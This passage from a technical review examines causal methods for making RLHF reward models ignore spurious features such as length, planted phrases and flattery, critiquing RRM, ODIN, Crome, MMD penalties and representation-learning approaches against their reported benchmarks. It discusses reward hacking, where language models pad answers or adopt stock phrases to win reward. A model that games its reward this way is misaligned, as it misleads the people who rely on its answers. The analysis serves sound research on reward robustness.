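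Some discovery methods can handle determinism. Li and colleagues' method looks for the graph with the fewest arrows that still satisfies the Markov condition, and it disregards independences that come only from determinism. It needs data on every variable and assumes no latent confounders. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several earlier methods and finds they recover only an equivalence class of graphs and ignore latent confounders. None of these methods would help here, because nobody measures S.

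Another option is to treat each response as a single variable with many components. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that faithfulness can fail among the components of such a variable and still hold between whole variables. But a graph whose only text variables are whole responses has no separate arrow from length to the label, so it cannot represent RRM's claim.

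Determinism can sometimes help causal analysis. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, show that an unidentifiable causal effect can become identifiable once the analyst knows that certain variables are functions of their parents. This result takes the causal graph as given, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to infer a missing arrow from an independence.

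Liu and colleagues could reply that A need not be an exact function of the responses, since their proof of Proposition 3.1 adds random noise to A. A could then be the length a rater perceives. The first independence would no longer be trivial, but testing it would require a record of what raters perceived. The extra examples have no such record, because a rule labels them and no rater reads them.

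It is also unclear what intervention the arrow from A to C describes, because changing the length of a response also changes its words. The claim that length has no effect therefore depends on which other features of the text are held fixed.

### The unmeasured quality signal

The proof of Proposition 3.1 uses a special case in which S and A are perfectly correlated. Suppose A always equals half of S, and the log-odds of a preference C are 2S. The log-odds also equal 1.5S + A, so models with and without an effect of A fit the data equally well. The algebra is correct, but the example violates Liu and colleagues' faithfulness assumption, because fixing S also fixes A, which makes A independent of C given S even when A influences C.

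A stronger argument for the same conclusion does not need this correlation. Suppose that raters' log-odds equal a sum S′, the lead in quality plus 0.5 for every 100 words of extra length. S′ is a function of the prompt and the two responses, and the label depends only on S′. A graph with S′ in place of S and no arrow from A to C therefore fits the data perfectly. The same substitution can remove the arrow from any such graph, whatever the data.

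The assumption that some S and A are together sufficient for the label is therefore easy to satisfy, because the preference probability could serve as S. The argument needs an S that contains only quality, and preference labels alone cannot provide one. The second independence, between A and C given S, would be informative if someone measured quality separately, for example by having experts check the facts in each response. In the extra examples, the only stand-in for S is whether a response belongs to the prompt, which does not distinguish good on-topic answers from bad ones.

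### Labels from a rule and labels from people

In the extra examples, artifacts have no influence on the label, because the rule assigns labels based only on where each response came from. But Proposition 3.2 is about training on these examples together with the originals, which were labelled by human raters. If the raters favoured longer responses, the original labels still reflect that.

Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good on-topic responses 60% of the time. The table compares a reward model that ignores length with one that shares the raters' bias.

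| Type of pair | Label in training | Model that ignores length | Model that shares the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good on-topic responses | Longer one wins 60% of the time | 50% for the longer | 60% for the longer |
| One on-topic, one off-topic | On-topic one wins | On-topic one wins | On-topic one wins |
| Two off-topic responses | Tie | 50% each | 50% each |

Both models fit the extra examples perfectly, but the biased model has the lower training loss on the original pairs, 0.673 per pair against 0.693. A flexible enough network with unlimited data would therefore keep the bias for on-topic pairs, which are the ones that matter when a language model's responses address the prompt. So even if the graph is right, Proposition 3.2 does not follow from its premises when read as a claim about the trained model. Any reduction in bias has to come from the network generalising what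 it learned about mismatched pairs to on-topic pairs.

### Virtues that do not depend on the prompt

Under the graph, anything that depends only on the responses is an artifact, including politeness, correct grammar and the absence of slurs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for safety, because their rule can make an unsafe response the winner for being on topic, and can produce a tie between a safe and an unsafe response when both are off topic. They suggest that future work filter the extra examples with a separate safety model, or have an AI system check them against rules on safety, style and factuality. Either remedy requires someone to list the qualities that should count regardless of the prompt, so the method loses some of its appeal as a way to remove artifacts without naming them.

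The opposite error is also possible. Flattery often means agreeing with an opinion the user stated in the prompt. It belongs to S in the graph because it depends on the prompt, so the extra examples don't train the model to ignore it.

### The graph as a guide to designing data

In their ICLR 2025 slides, Liu and colleagues still wrote that they "directly learn a artifact-free reward model". It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the graph is a heuristic that suggested a useful dataset, and that a simple symmetry explains why the dataset is useful.

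In the eight pairs with one on-topic response, half of the winners and half of the losers are responses that raters originally chose, and the rest are responses they rejected. Since the examples are matched at random, any feature that depends on a single response has the same distribution among winners and losers. A model that never read the prompt would therefore do no better than chance on these pairs, whatever feature it used. This holds for emoji, stock phrases and artifacts that nobody has noticed, and it requires neither faithfulness nor sufficient statistics.

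The symmetry also makes artifacts much less useful across the whole dataset. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs, it wins about 51% across all 15 types of pair, counting a tie as half a win. The heuristic reading therefore supports the limited claim that response-only features carry almost no information about the label unless the model also uses the prompt.

Liu and colleagues trained on only part of the full set. They scored a random half of the extra examples with an ordinary reward model and kept those on which its prediction was off by at least 0.2. This left 2.4 million training examples, including the 700,000 originals. The filter breaks the exact symmetry because it favours pairs in which something attractive about an off-topic response misled the ordinary model. That is probably why the winning responses in the final training data were shorter on average than the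 losing ones.

### What the 2024 experiments showed

Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM from Gemma-2-9b-it, an open language model with nine billion parameters. They tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the better answer is known.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary model | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
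| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

They then used each reward model to train a language model and compared its answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval-2. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if length had no effect. The comparison included ODIN, an earlier method by Chen and colleagues that gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training pushes the quality output's correlation with length towards zero, and only that output is used to train the language model.

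| Reward model used in training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Plain win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46 | 41.07 | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 48.29 | 37.13 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.49 | 43.31 | 1,723 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73 | 43.24 | 1,722 |

The experiment that bears most directly on the causal claim used a planted phrase. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of the chosen responses and trained both RRM and an ordinary reward model on the altered data. They then sampled 8 or 64 answers to each prompt, added the phrase to a random 5% to 50% of them, and had each model pick the best answer. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. A similar test with an emoji had the same outcome. Because the experimenters placed the phrase at random, no common cause can explain the difference.

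The symmetry explains part of this result. In the altered original pairs, a response with the phrase always beats one without it, but across all 15 types of pair, before filtering, it wins only about 53% of the time. A network that learned a separate rule for the original on-topic pairs would still favour the phrase there. RRM's greater resistance shows that the network carried over some of what it learned from mismatched pairs. This is evidence that RRM is less sensitive to one artifact, but it doesn't show that the arrow is missing for all of them.

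Most of the other results also fit a simpler explanation, that mismatched responses teach the reward model to check whether an answer is relevant. One example is the large gain on Chat Hard, where many pairs set a correct answer against a polished answer to a slightly different instruction. A model that had learned to check relevance would improve there even if it still favored longer answers. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues explicitly train the reward model for relevance, using a signal based on how well an answer reveals the intent of its prompt.

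The results without ties support the same conclusion. Ties pair two off-topic responses, which differ only in features that the graph counts as artifacts, so they teach the model most directly to ignore those features. Yet leaving them out lowered the length-controlled win rate by less than one point and changed the average length by one character. Nearly all of the gains came from the pairs with one on-topic response. These pairs both teach relevance and balance the artifacts, and the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. One way to find out would be to choose mismatched pairs in which the winner is longer 60% of the time, as in the original data. If most of the gains remained, relevance would be the better explanation.

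The graph can help to explain why the Reasoning score fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding. In an appendix on a smaller, two-billion-parameter model, whose Reasoning score fell from 72.30 to 70.08, they also suggest that the drop may be due to reasoning being context-free. A proof with an arithmetic error is faulty whatever the prompt was, but under the rule it may count as equal to a correct proof.

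### Later reruns of RRM and ODIN

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) retrained RRM on UltraFeedback, one of the eight sources in the original mixture, as a baseline for its own method. The Chat Hard score again rose, from 63.64 to 71.05, but the RewardBench average rose by only 1.3 points and Safety fell from 77.48 to 74.70. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor, RRM gained most in Focus, the category that tests whether a model prefers on-topic answers, rising from 58.59 to 75.15. No other category rose by more than four points, and factuality fell by three. The relevance account would predict this pattern.

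The effect on length did not carry over well. Srivastava and colleagues selected RewardBench pairs in which the correct response was at least 20 tokens shorter than the incorrect one. The ordinary model was right on 65.25% of them and RRM on 68.60%, compared with 82.54% for RRM on the full benchmark. Some of that gap may be because the selected pairs are harder in other ways. A language model trained with RRM also wrote slightly longer answers than one trained with the ordinary reward model, averaging 3,774 against 3,572. Liu and colleagues had found a large reduction. If the extra examples had removed the influence of length by construction, changing the source of the original pairs should not have made this much difference.

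ODIN shortened answers in all three papers that tested it, but its effect on quality varied. Liu and colleagues found that it raised the length-controlled win rate by about 15 points over the ordinary reward model, while Srivastava and colleagues found that the rate fell from 52.4% to 41.5%. All these figures come from teams that used ODIN as a baseline for their own methods, so ODIN's designers might have tuned it better.

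Liu and colleagues describe ODIN as a special case of their framework with length as the only artifact, because a lack of correlation is necessary for the independence they want. It isn't sufficient, and a penalty on correlation can produce a score in which length's correlation with quality cancels a direct penalty on length. Suppose that quality and length are standardised and have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because complete answers tend to be longer. The score "quality minus half of length" has zero correlation with length, but of two equally good responses, the one that is a standard deviation longer scores half a point less.

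### Crome and the language model as judge of causes

For their method, Crome, Srivastava and colleagues divide the features of an answer into causal attributes, such as accuracy, and spurious ones, such as formatting. They assume that true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes, and that the relation between causal attributes and quality would stay the same with different raters. Unlike RRM's graph, theirs allows hidden common causes to link the spurious attributes with both the question and the causal attributes.

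The method proceeds as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, reads each question and lists the attributes that should matter for its answer.
2. The same model rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the better version is the winner.
3. The method also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, much as RRM does.
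4. After filtering out pairs that an ordinary reward model already handles well, the reward model trains on the rest together with the original data.

On RewardBench, Crome scored 87.84, against 82.54 for RRM and 81.22 for the ordinary model. Its Safety score rose to 87.14 and its Reasoning score to 94.39. Crome was right on 83.08% of the pairs whose correct response was at least 20 tokens shorter, about 14 points more than RRM. It kept its advantage when RRM received 25% or 50% more data to match the resources used for the rewrites. These results suggest that targeted rewrites reduce reliance on length far better than mismatched responses do, at least on this benchmark.

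Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on 23 kinds of edit that preserve an input's meaning, such as paraphrases and altered punctuation. Crome's average accuracy was 73.07%, against 64.68% for RRM. Crome did better on 21 of the 23, but about 31 points worse on one that appends code. A reward model insensitive to spurious attributes in general should not have this weakness.

The new assumption is that the language model's list is right and that each rewrite changes only its target. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites are imperfect and may also change some spurious attributes. In one of their examples, the question asks for two causes of global warming, and the rewrite for accuracy begins with a note that it is "expanded". If more accurate versions are usually longer, these pairs train the reward model to favor length as well as accuracy, which the other rewrites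 and the ties would then have to correct.

The choice of attributes matters, since performance fell substantially when Srivastava and colleagues replaced the list with five features that are often spurious, including length and emoji. With a weaker language model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, the RewardBench average was 85.15, still higher than RRM's. The trained reward models also scored two to three points higher on RewardBench than the language models that had supplied their attributes and rewrites, so the method does more than copy those models' judgments. But a reward model can still inherit the language model's biases. If the language model treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, its rewrites will link the two, and tests with the same bias will not detect the problem.

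Another comparison complicates the causal interpretation. Srivastava and colleagues tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, and ties between answers that the language model had rewritten to have the same causal content. Both keep the original question, so in principle they come closer to the counterfactual in which style changes and quality doesn't. But ties under an unrelated question worked best. Perhaps the rewrites meant to preserve content did not fully do so, or perhaps practice in judging relevance again produced part of the gain.

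The paper also changed how it presents its graph. An earlier version, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), cited Crome's "explicit grounding in a causal graph model" as its advantage over RRM. The 2026 version calls the causal model conceptual and says the implementation relies on proxy attributes from a language model, which is close to the defence of RRM's graph as a heuristic.

### Rewriting answers to a different length

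Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, deal only with length. In their graph, content and length are inputs to the response instead of features computed from it. This makes an intervention on length easier to describe, because a writer can express the same content in more or fewer words. They explicitly assume that content and length together are an approximately complete description of a response, that one can change while the other stays the same, and that any preference between responses of about the same length reflects content.

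They took 50,000 pairs in which raters had preferred the longer response and had GPT-4o-mini produce about 945,000 variants. Some kept the content and changed the length, for instance by adding or removing filler. Others kept the length and made the content worse. To diagnose length bias, they checked whether a reference reward model reversed its preference when the lengths changed. If it preferred a long response A to a short response B, but preferred B to a shortened version of A, they attributed the original preference to length. They flagged the 47.43% of pairs for which more than half of these comparisons reversed. They then trained reward models to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer original responses to versions of the same length with worse content.

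The reference model thus labels the shortened pair and can override the human rater, though it is itself suspected of bias. The inference also depends on the shortened A being as good as the original. If GPT-4o-mini cut a useful example, B may deserve to win, and the reversal would not be evidence of length bias. A separate classifier checked whether the content had survived and passed more than 99% of these variants, so either the rewrites preserved content very well or the check was lenient. The 47.43% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how reliable the reference model was, because a model that chose at random in every comparison would flag up to half of the pairs.

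The test results make this a practical concern. On Chatbot Arena comparisons where people preferred the much shorter response, the baseline reward model was right only 24.9% of the time, compared with 49.3% after full retraining on the new data and 46.3% for ODIN. That is good evidence that the strong preference for length had gone, but a model that ignored length and guessed would score 50%. On RewardBench, where guessing also gives 50%, all five reward models in the study averaged between 48.6% and 50.6%. The baseline scored 71.8% on Chat and 33.4% on Safety, while the retrained model scored 49.1% and 52.9%. Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance, but it could equally mean that training removed the length signal without teaching the model much about content.

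The language models trained with these reward models did better than such accuracies would suggest. The length-controlled win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 18.97% to 37.18% and the plain win rate from 28.45% to 32.55%, while the average response length fell from 2,048 to 1,118. Removing a harmful incentive may be enough to improve a small language model, even if the reward model cannot reliably pick the better answer on a benchmark.

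Researchers can also use rewrites to measure an effect instead of training it away. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues use a language model to change one attribute of a response, then estimate how much a reward model's score depends on that attribute. They treat the rewrites as imperfect counterfactuals, so they rewrite twice and compare two rewritten versions. This tests the trained network directly, but it assumes that the side effects of the two rewrites cancel out.

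## Can a training penalty or a learned representation remove a spurious factor?

Several groups have tried to make reward models ignore spurious factors without using rewritten answers, which are expensive to produce and often change more than the intended feature. Some add a penalty to the training objective that pushes scores towards statistical independence from a named factor, such as length. Others train a network to split each answer into a relevant and an irrelevant part, and give the reward model only the relevant part. Both approaches aim for a counterfactual property, that changing only the spurious factor would leave the score unchanged, but training can use only patterns in the data.

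### Which independence an invariant score implies

The formal definition of counterfactual invariance comes from Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let T be a text, let Z be a factor that should not matter, and let T(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. A score f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(T(z)) = f(T(z′)) for all values z and z′.

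Veitch and colleagues asked what observable signature an invariant score must leave in ordinary data. The answer depends on the causal graph:

| How the data arose | What an invariant score must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The text causes the label; Z and the label may have a hidden common cause, but nobody selected the data on them | f(T) is independent of Z |
| The text causes the label; the data may be selected on Z and the label, but the two have no hidden common cause, and the parts of the text that Z affects add no information about the label beyond Z itself | f(T) is independent of Z given the label |
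| The label causes the text | f(T) is independent of Z given the label |

The rules of d-separation explain the difference. An invariant score uses only the part of the text that Z does not affect. Suppose a hidden common cause links Z and the label. If the text causes the label, the label is a collider on the path between Z and the text, so the path is closed unless we condition on the label. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's rating shapes the review, the label is the middle of a chain, and conditioning on it closes the path. A penalty that enforces the wrong independence therefore penalizes the invariant score the developer wants. In Veitch and colleagues' experiments on reviews of this kind, a strong penalty of the wrong type still made predictors less sensitive to Z but reduced their accuracy.

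Raters read responses before they choose, so for preference data the usual signature is unconditional independence between the score and Z. But none of these graphs includes a common cause of Z and the text. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) covers that case with a more general result, which says that an invariant score must be independent of Z given any set of variables sufficient to correct for confounding between Z and the score. Nobody can check this condition if the confounder is unmeasured.

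### Independence without invariance

The converse inference, from independence to invariance, fails. Suppose a classifier approves half of the short answers and half of the long ones, so its verdict is independent of length. It might approve the same half of the answers at any length and reject the rest, so that changing the length would change no verdict. It might instead approve one half only when long and the other half only when short, in which case changing the length would reverse every verdict, as in the exclusive-or example. Any mixture of the two fits the data equally well.

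If the classifier approves 90% of answers at both lengths, a change of length can reverse at most 20% of its verdicts. That limit comes from the high approval rate, not from the independence. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences implies any bound on the probability that an output stays the same. They also show that among discrete models satisfying the required independences, the invariant ones have measure zero.

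The measure-zero defence of faithfulness supports the opposite conclusion because it covers all the coefficients a system could have had, whereas Fawkes and Evans consider only models that already satisfy the independence. Their comparison is better for a trained reward model whose developers imposed the independence with a penalty.

Another theorem is that, for almost all discrete causal models, an invariant score can use only variables that Z does not affect, so the score must be constant if Z affects every input. Fawkes and Evans give an exception in which Z changes a number by exactly two, so a score that depends only on whether the number is odd or even is invariant. Text may be another exception, since a short answer and a long one can contain the same facts, but a developer would have to argue for that separately.

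### A penalty across length bins

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to reward models. It divides the prompt and response into a part that the spurious factor Z does not affect, a part that does not influence the preference label, and a remainder connected with both Z and the label. An invariant reward may use only the part that Z does not affect. Nobody knows which features belong to that part, so the method relies on the observable signature.

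The penalty uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It looks for the function g, within a chosen class, whose average differs most between distributions P and Q:

MMD(P, Q) = max over g of (average of g under P − average of g under Q)².

With a rich enough class of functions, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. This makes it stricter than a penalty on correlation, which a curved relationship can escape. For a factor with many values, such as length, Wang and colleagues sort the responses into bins and minimise

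preference loss + λ × (sum of MMD between the scores in every pair of bins),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Differences in length within a bin carry no penalty. The researchers also tested a conditional variant, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

Independence is not always necessary for invariance. Wang and colleagues describe it as "merely a necessary condition" and hope that it will guide training towards an invariant model, but their argument assumes that the part of the text that Z does not affect is also independent of Z. That assumption is false if the two have a common cause.

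### When effort raises both quality and length

Suppose that an unmeasured variable U, the effort that went into a response, raises both its quality Q and its length A:

Q = U + e₁
A = U + e₂

where U, e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Length has no effect on quality. A reward equal to Q is therefore invariant, since padding a response leaves its score unchanged. But Q and A have a correlation of 0.5, so the penalty counts against this reward.

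The reward Q − A/2 avoids this penalty, just as this kind of score can avoid ODIN's correlation penalty. Its covariance with A is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0, and because the variables are Gaussian, it is independent of length. But it is not invariant, because at fixed quality each extra unit of length still lowers the reward by half a unit. The reward also loses a quarter of the variance in quality.

The penalty can do more harm than the bias it removes. The penalised reward, Q − A/2, picks the better of two random responses 83% of the time. An ordinary reward model that has learned Q + 0.2A from raters with a mild length bias picks the better one 95% of the time. An ordinary model that learned Q + hA would do worse than the penalised one only if h were greater than 1, meaning that raters valued a unit of length more than a unit of quality. Training a language model on either reward would also distort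 its answers. With Q + 0.2A it would pad them, and with Q − A/2 it would give up as much as half a unit of quality to make an answer one unit shorter.

Measuring effort would show which reward is invariant. Among responses with the same effort U, Q depends only on e₁ and length A depends only on e₂, so Q is independent of length, while Q − A/2 has a covariance of −½ with it. Without a measure of effort, the test favours the wrong reward, and more data of the same kind does not help.

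### Results on four biases

Wang and colleagues tested both penalties on language models based on Llama-3 8B. The table shows some of their results. For the bias and discrimination scores, values closer to zero are better.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts where all 50 sampled answers contained a planted phrase (%) | 92.67 | 62.64 | 19.78 |
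| Bias from mentions of price, Yelp reviews | 18.88 | 6.86 | 0.52 |
| Bias from mentions of music, IMDB reviews | 13.49 | 9.52 | 2.86 |
| Accuracy on IMDB reviews that mention music (%) | 73.98 | 88.35 | 55.73 |
| Average discrimination score | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

In the sycophancy test, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to chosen responses with 80% probability and to rejected ones with 20% probability. The conditional penalty did much better, although the graph implies the unconditional one. This is probably because the researchers added the phrase according to which response was chosen, so a perfect judge of correctness would give high scores mostly to responses with the phrase. The unconditional penalty would penalize that judge, but the conditional penalty would not, because the phrase is random among the chosen responses. The reverse can be true for natural preference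 data. If length directly influences the rater's choice, as in Wang and colleagues' graph, conditioning on the choice opens a path between length and quality.

The 19.78% figure may also exaggerate the improvement. A prompt counts only if the phrase appears in all 50 answers, so a language model that used it 97% of the time, independently in each answer, would score about 22%. The user's tentative answer in these prompts was also always correct, so the test measures dependence on a stock phrase rather than flattery.

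For length, the penalised models won more comparisons than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Stronger MMD penalties led the reward model to rank shorter responses higher. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced length bias, but the model could instead have acquired a bias against length, as in the effort example.

In the concept-bias experiments, a topic such as price or music was correlated with positive ratings in the training reviews. Both penalties reduced the bias on every topic. But on the IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty lowered average accuracy when the topic was present to about 58%, compared with 74% for the ordinary model. Guessing would give 50% accuracy and no bias, so part of the conditional penalty's bias reduction on IMDB may reflect a weaker classifier. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88% but removed less of the bias.

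For discrimination, the researchers sorted demographic terms into 60 bins, so the penalty compares 1,770 pairs of bins. The unconditional penalty reduced the average score by about half. The effects were uneven, and the conditional penalty raised the gender score from 0.181 to 0.264 on questions that only implied a person's gender. These results show that the penalties often weaken a dependence that developers have named in advance, but not that any of the trained models is invariant.

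### Why hidden factors are unidentifiable by default

A different strategy is to recover the factors behind a text and discard the spurious ones. The difficulty is that many different sets of factors can explain the same data. Suppose that accuracy a and verbosity v are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and that together they determine the text. Now define

b = (a + v)/√2 and c = (a − v)/√2.

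The variables b and c are also independent Gaussians with variance 1, and they determine the text as well as a and v do, because a and v can be calculated from them. A network that has learned b and c fits the data perfectly. If it keeps b as its "accuracy" factor, the reward will depend equally on accuracy and verbosity.

The same construction works for any independent continuous factors, because one can stretch them into Gaussian form, rotate them as above, and stretch them back. Recovering independent factors from an unknown nonlinear mixture is called nonlinear independent component analysis, and it has infinitely many solutions. If the mixture is linear, researchers can recover factors that are not Gaussian. Otherwise, they need further assumptions, for instance that the factors' distribution varies across several datasets or that each observation depends on only a few factors.

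### Recovering factors with the help of a surrogate

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that the analyst records a surrogate, a variable that stands for the spurious attribute, such as response length or the presence of a phrase. They call hidden variables spurious if they depend on the surrogate, and they call the largest set that is independent of it bias-free. In Theorem 1, they state that the bias-free variables can be recovered up to an invertible transformation, which means the learned variables may differ from the true ones but contain the same information.

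The theorem assumes that the hidden variables determine the text through an invertible function, and that the learned model reproduces the joint distribution of text and surrogate. It also assumes sufficient variability, meaning that the probability of every event that depends on the spurious variables changes with the surrogate. The proof is by contradiction. If the learned variables depended on a spurious variable, the probability of some event defined by them would change with the surrogate, which is impossible because the learned variables are independent of the surrogate.

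Sufficient variability is a very strong assumption. Suppose the surrogate is 0 or 1, and a spurious variable v is Gaussian with variance 1 and a mean equal to the surrogate. Then v lies between −0.5 and 1.5 with probability 0.62 for both values of the surrogate, so the assumption fails. The conclusion also fails, because (v − 0.5)² has the same distribution for both values. A network could therefore learn "bias-free variable plus (v − 0.5)²", which is independent of the surrogate but changes with v. By a theorem of Lyapunov, events with unchanged probability exist whenever the spurious variables are continuous and the surrogate has finitely many values. The assumption as Ng and colleagues state it therefore requires infinitely many values, although they say that two are enough.

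The definition of "bias-free" causes a separate problem, because Ng and colleagues treat independence from the surrogate as equivalent to counterfactual invariance. In the effort example, quality depends statistically on length, so it counts as spurious even though length does not affect it. If the hidden variables are U, e₁ and e₂, only e₁ is independent of length, and a reward based on e₁ loses half of the variance in quality. The variability assumption also fails, because U − e₂ is independent of length even though both variables are spurious.

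To apply the theory, Ng and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They add a penalty on dependence between the bias-free numbers and the surrogate, similar to Wang and colleagues' penalty. They then train a reward model on the bias-free numbers alone. In synthetic data with a two-valued surrogate, the learned and true bias-free variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83. This result is encouraging, but Theorem 1 does not cover a two-valued surrogate.

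On text, they varied how strongly a spurious cue went with the right answer and recorded each model's worst accuracy:

| Reward model | Planted phrase | Review topic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| MMD penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The method was clearly the most robust, although 0.60 is poor for deciding whether a shoe review is positive. A further comparison suggests that the separation was incomplete and the supposedly spurious numbers also carried some information about sentiment. When Ng and colleagues trained a reward model only on those numbers, its worst accuracy was 0.53. The test included cases in which the link between topic and rating was reversed, where a model that relied on topic alone would do far worse than chance.

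### Using differences between annotators

If there is no surrogate, Ng and colleagues propose using disagreement between annotators. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables plus noise. In their illustration, one annotator responds to variables 1 to 4 and another to variables 3 to 5, so they share variables 3 and 4. The shared variables can be recovered up to an invertible transformation if the hidden variables and the annotators' weights vary enough (Theorem 2). With n hidden variables, this requires n linearly independent sets of weights, so 50 variables would need at least 50 annotators.

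Theorem 2 identifies what the annotators share, which may differ from what developers want. Corollary 1 equates the two by also assuming that every annotator responds to all the bias-free variables and that no spurious variable influences every annotator. Under these assumptions, length counts as bias-free if every annotator gives even slight credit for it, and accuracy does not if one annotator never checks facts. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious factor common to everyone would be indistinguishable from a genuine one. This is a serious restriction because length and flattery are a concern precisely when most raters respond to them, and because annotators may also share goals that confound their feedback.

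The theorem also assumes that each annotator's reward is a noisy number, whereas preference datasets usually record only choices between pairs. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a surrogate, so they provide no evidence on whether the annotator version works in practice.

### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, do not require developers to name the spurious factor. Their network turns a language model's internal summary of a response into two lists of numbers, a "causal" list of 128 and a "non-causal" list of 512. Training combines several objectives:

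- The reward depends only on the causal list and has to predict the raters' choices.
- Both lists together have to reconstruct the original summary.
- An adversary tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal list, and the encoder learns to make the adversary fail.
- Compression penalties discourage both lists from holding unnecessary information.

The adversary removes information about preferences only from the non-causal list, which the reward model does not use. If raters favour long answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal list, while the preference objective rewards keeping it in the causal list that the reward model uses. Only the compression penalty works against this, and it applies to useful information too.

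Yang and colleagues prove that the reward-relevant factors can be recovered up to an invertible transformation. They assume that the reward depends only on those factors and that the data come from environments that differ only in the spurious ones. The theorem also requires three conditions:

- **Variability.** The probability of any event that depends on the spurious factors differs between some pair of environments. As with Ng and colleagues' assumption, this is impossible for continuous factors and finitely many environments.
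- **Invariance.** The learned causal list has the same distribution in every environment.
- **Minimal sufficiency.** The true factors contain everything needed to predict the reward and nothing more, and the learned list is also sufficient to predict it.

Variability and invariance together imply that the learned representation ignores the spurious factors, and minimal sufficiency implies that it keeps all the relevant ones. But the theorem assumes its main requirement, that the trained network is invariant, and the training objective contains no term for environments. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that this training procedure produces such a network. Length also counts as reward-relevant if raters' choices stand in for the reward and length sways those choices.

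The experiments provide better support. On two mathematics test sets similar to the training data, the new reward model chose the right response in 70.1% of pairs, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model. On five other mathematics benchmarks, the figures were 85.6% and 83.0%. A language model trained with the new reward model correctly answered 74.0% of the problems in the first two sets, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary reward model.

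To measure length sensitivity, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred mathematics solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation of those averages was 0.03 for their model, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. All the preferred solutions were correct, so differences in correctness could not confound the comparison, but problem difficulty could still influence both length and score.

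In another test, they planted the phrase from the RRM experiment in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training responses, then added it at random to 30% of the test responses. Accuracy was 59.2% for the ordinary model, 67.1% with the MMD penalty and 70.6% for the new model. A simpler method, with one compressed list and no adversary, reached 66.8%, so compression alone accounts for about two-thirds of the new model's improvement over the ordinary one. Why the rest of the design helps is less clear. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points when they removed the compression penalty from the causal list, but by 6.7 points when they removed it from the list that the reward never uses.

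The most direct causal evidence comes from editing only the final answers of mathematics solutions. When the researchers replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the new model lowered its score in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary model in 65.0%. When they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, the scores rose in 86.6% and 63.7% of cases. Testing both directions is useful because either edit can make the answer inconsistent with the working, and a model that only penalized inconsistency would often lower the score both times. The test shows that the model responds to a feature that should matter. An equivalent test of invariance would lengthen a solution without changing its reasoning or answer.

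### Predicting the prompt from the response

The relevance method of Lu and colleagues uses a graph in which a prompt's intent W and an artifact variable Z produce the response. They assume that W and Z are sufficient statistics for the response, that Z is independent of the prompt, and that the response's numerical representation is the sum f(W) + g(Z). The independence assumption is doubtful when the artifact is length, since some prompts call for longer answers than others.

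A decoder learns to predict the prompt's representation from the response's. Its squared error is the semantic alignment score, and a low score means the prompt's content can be inferred from the response. Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, expecting artifacts to vary between responses and average out.

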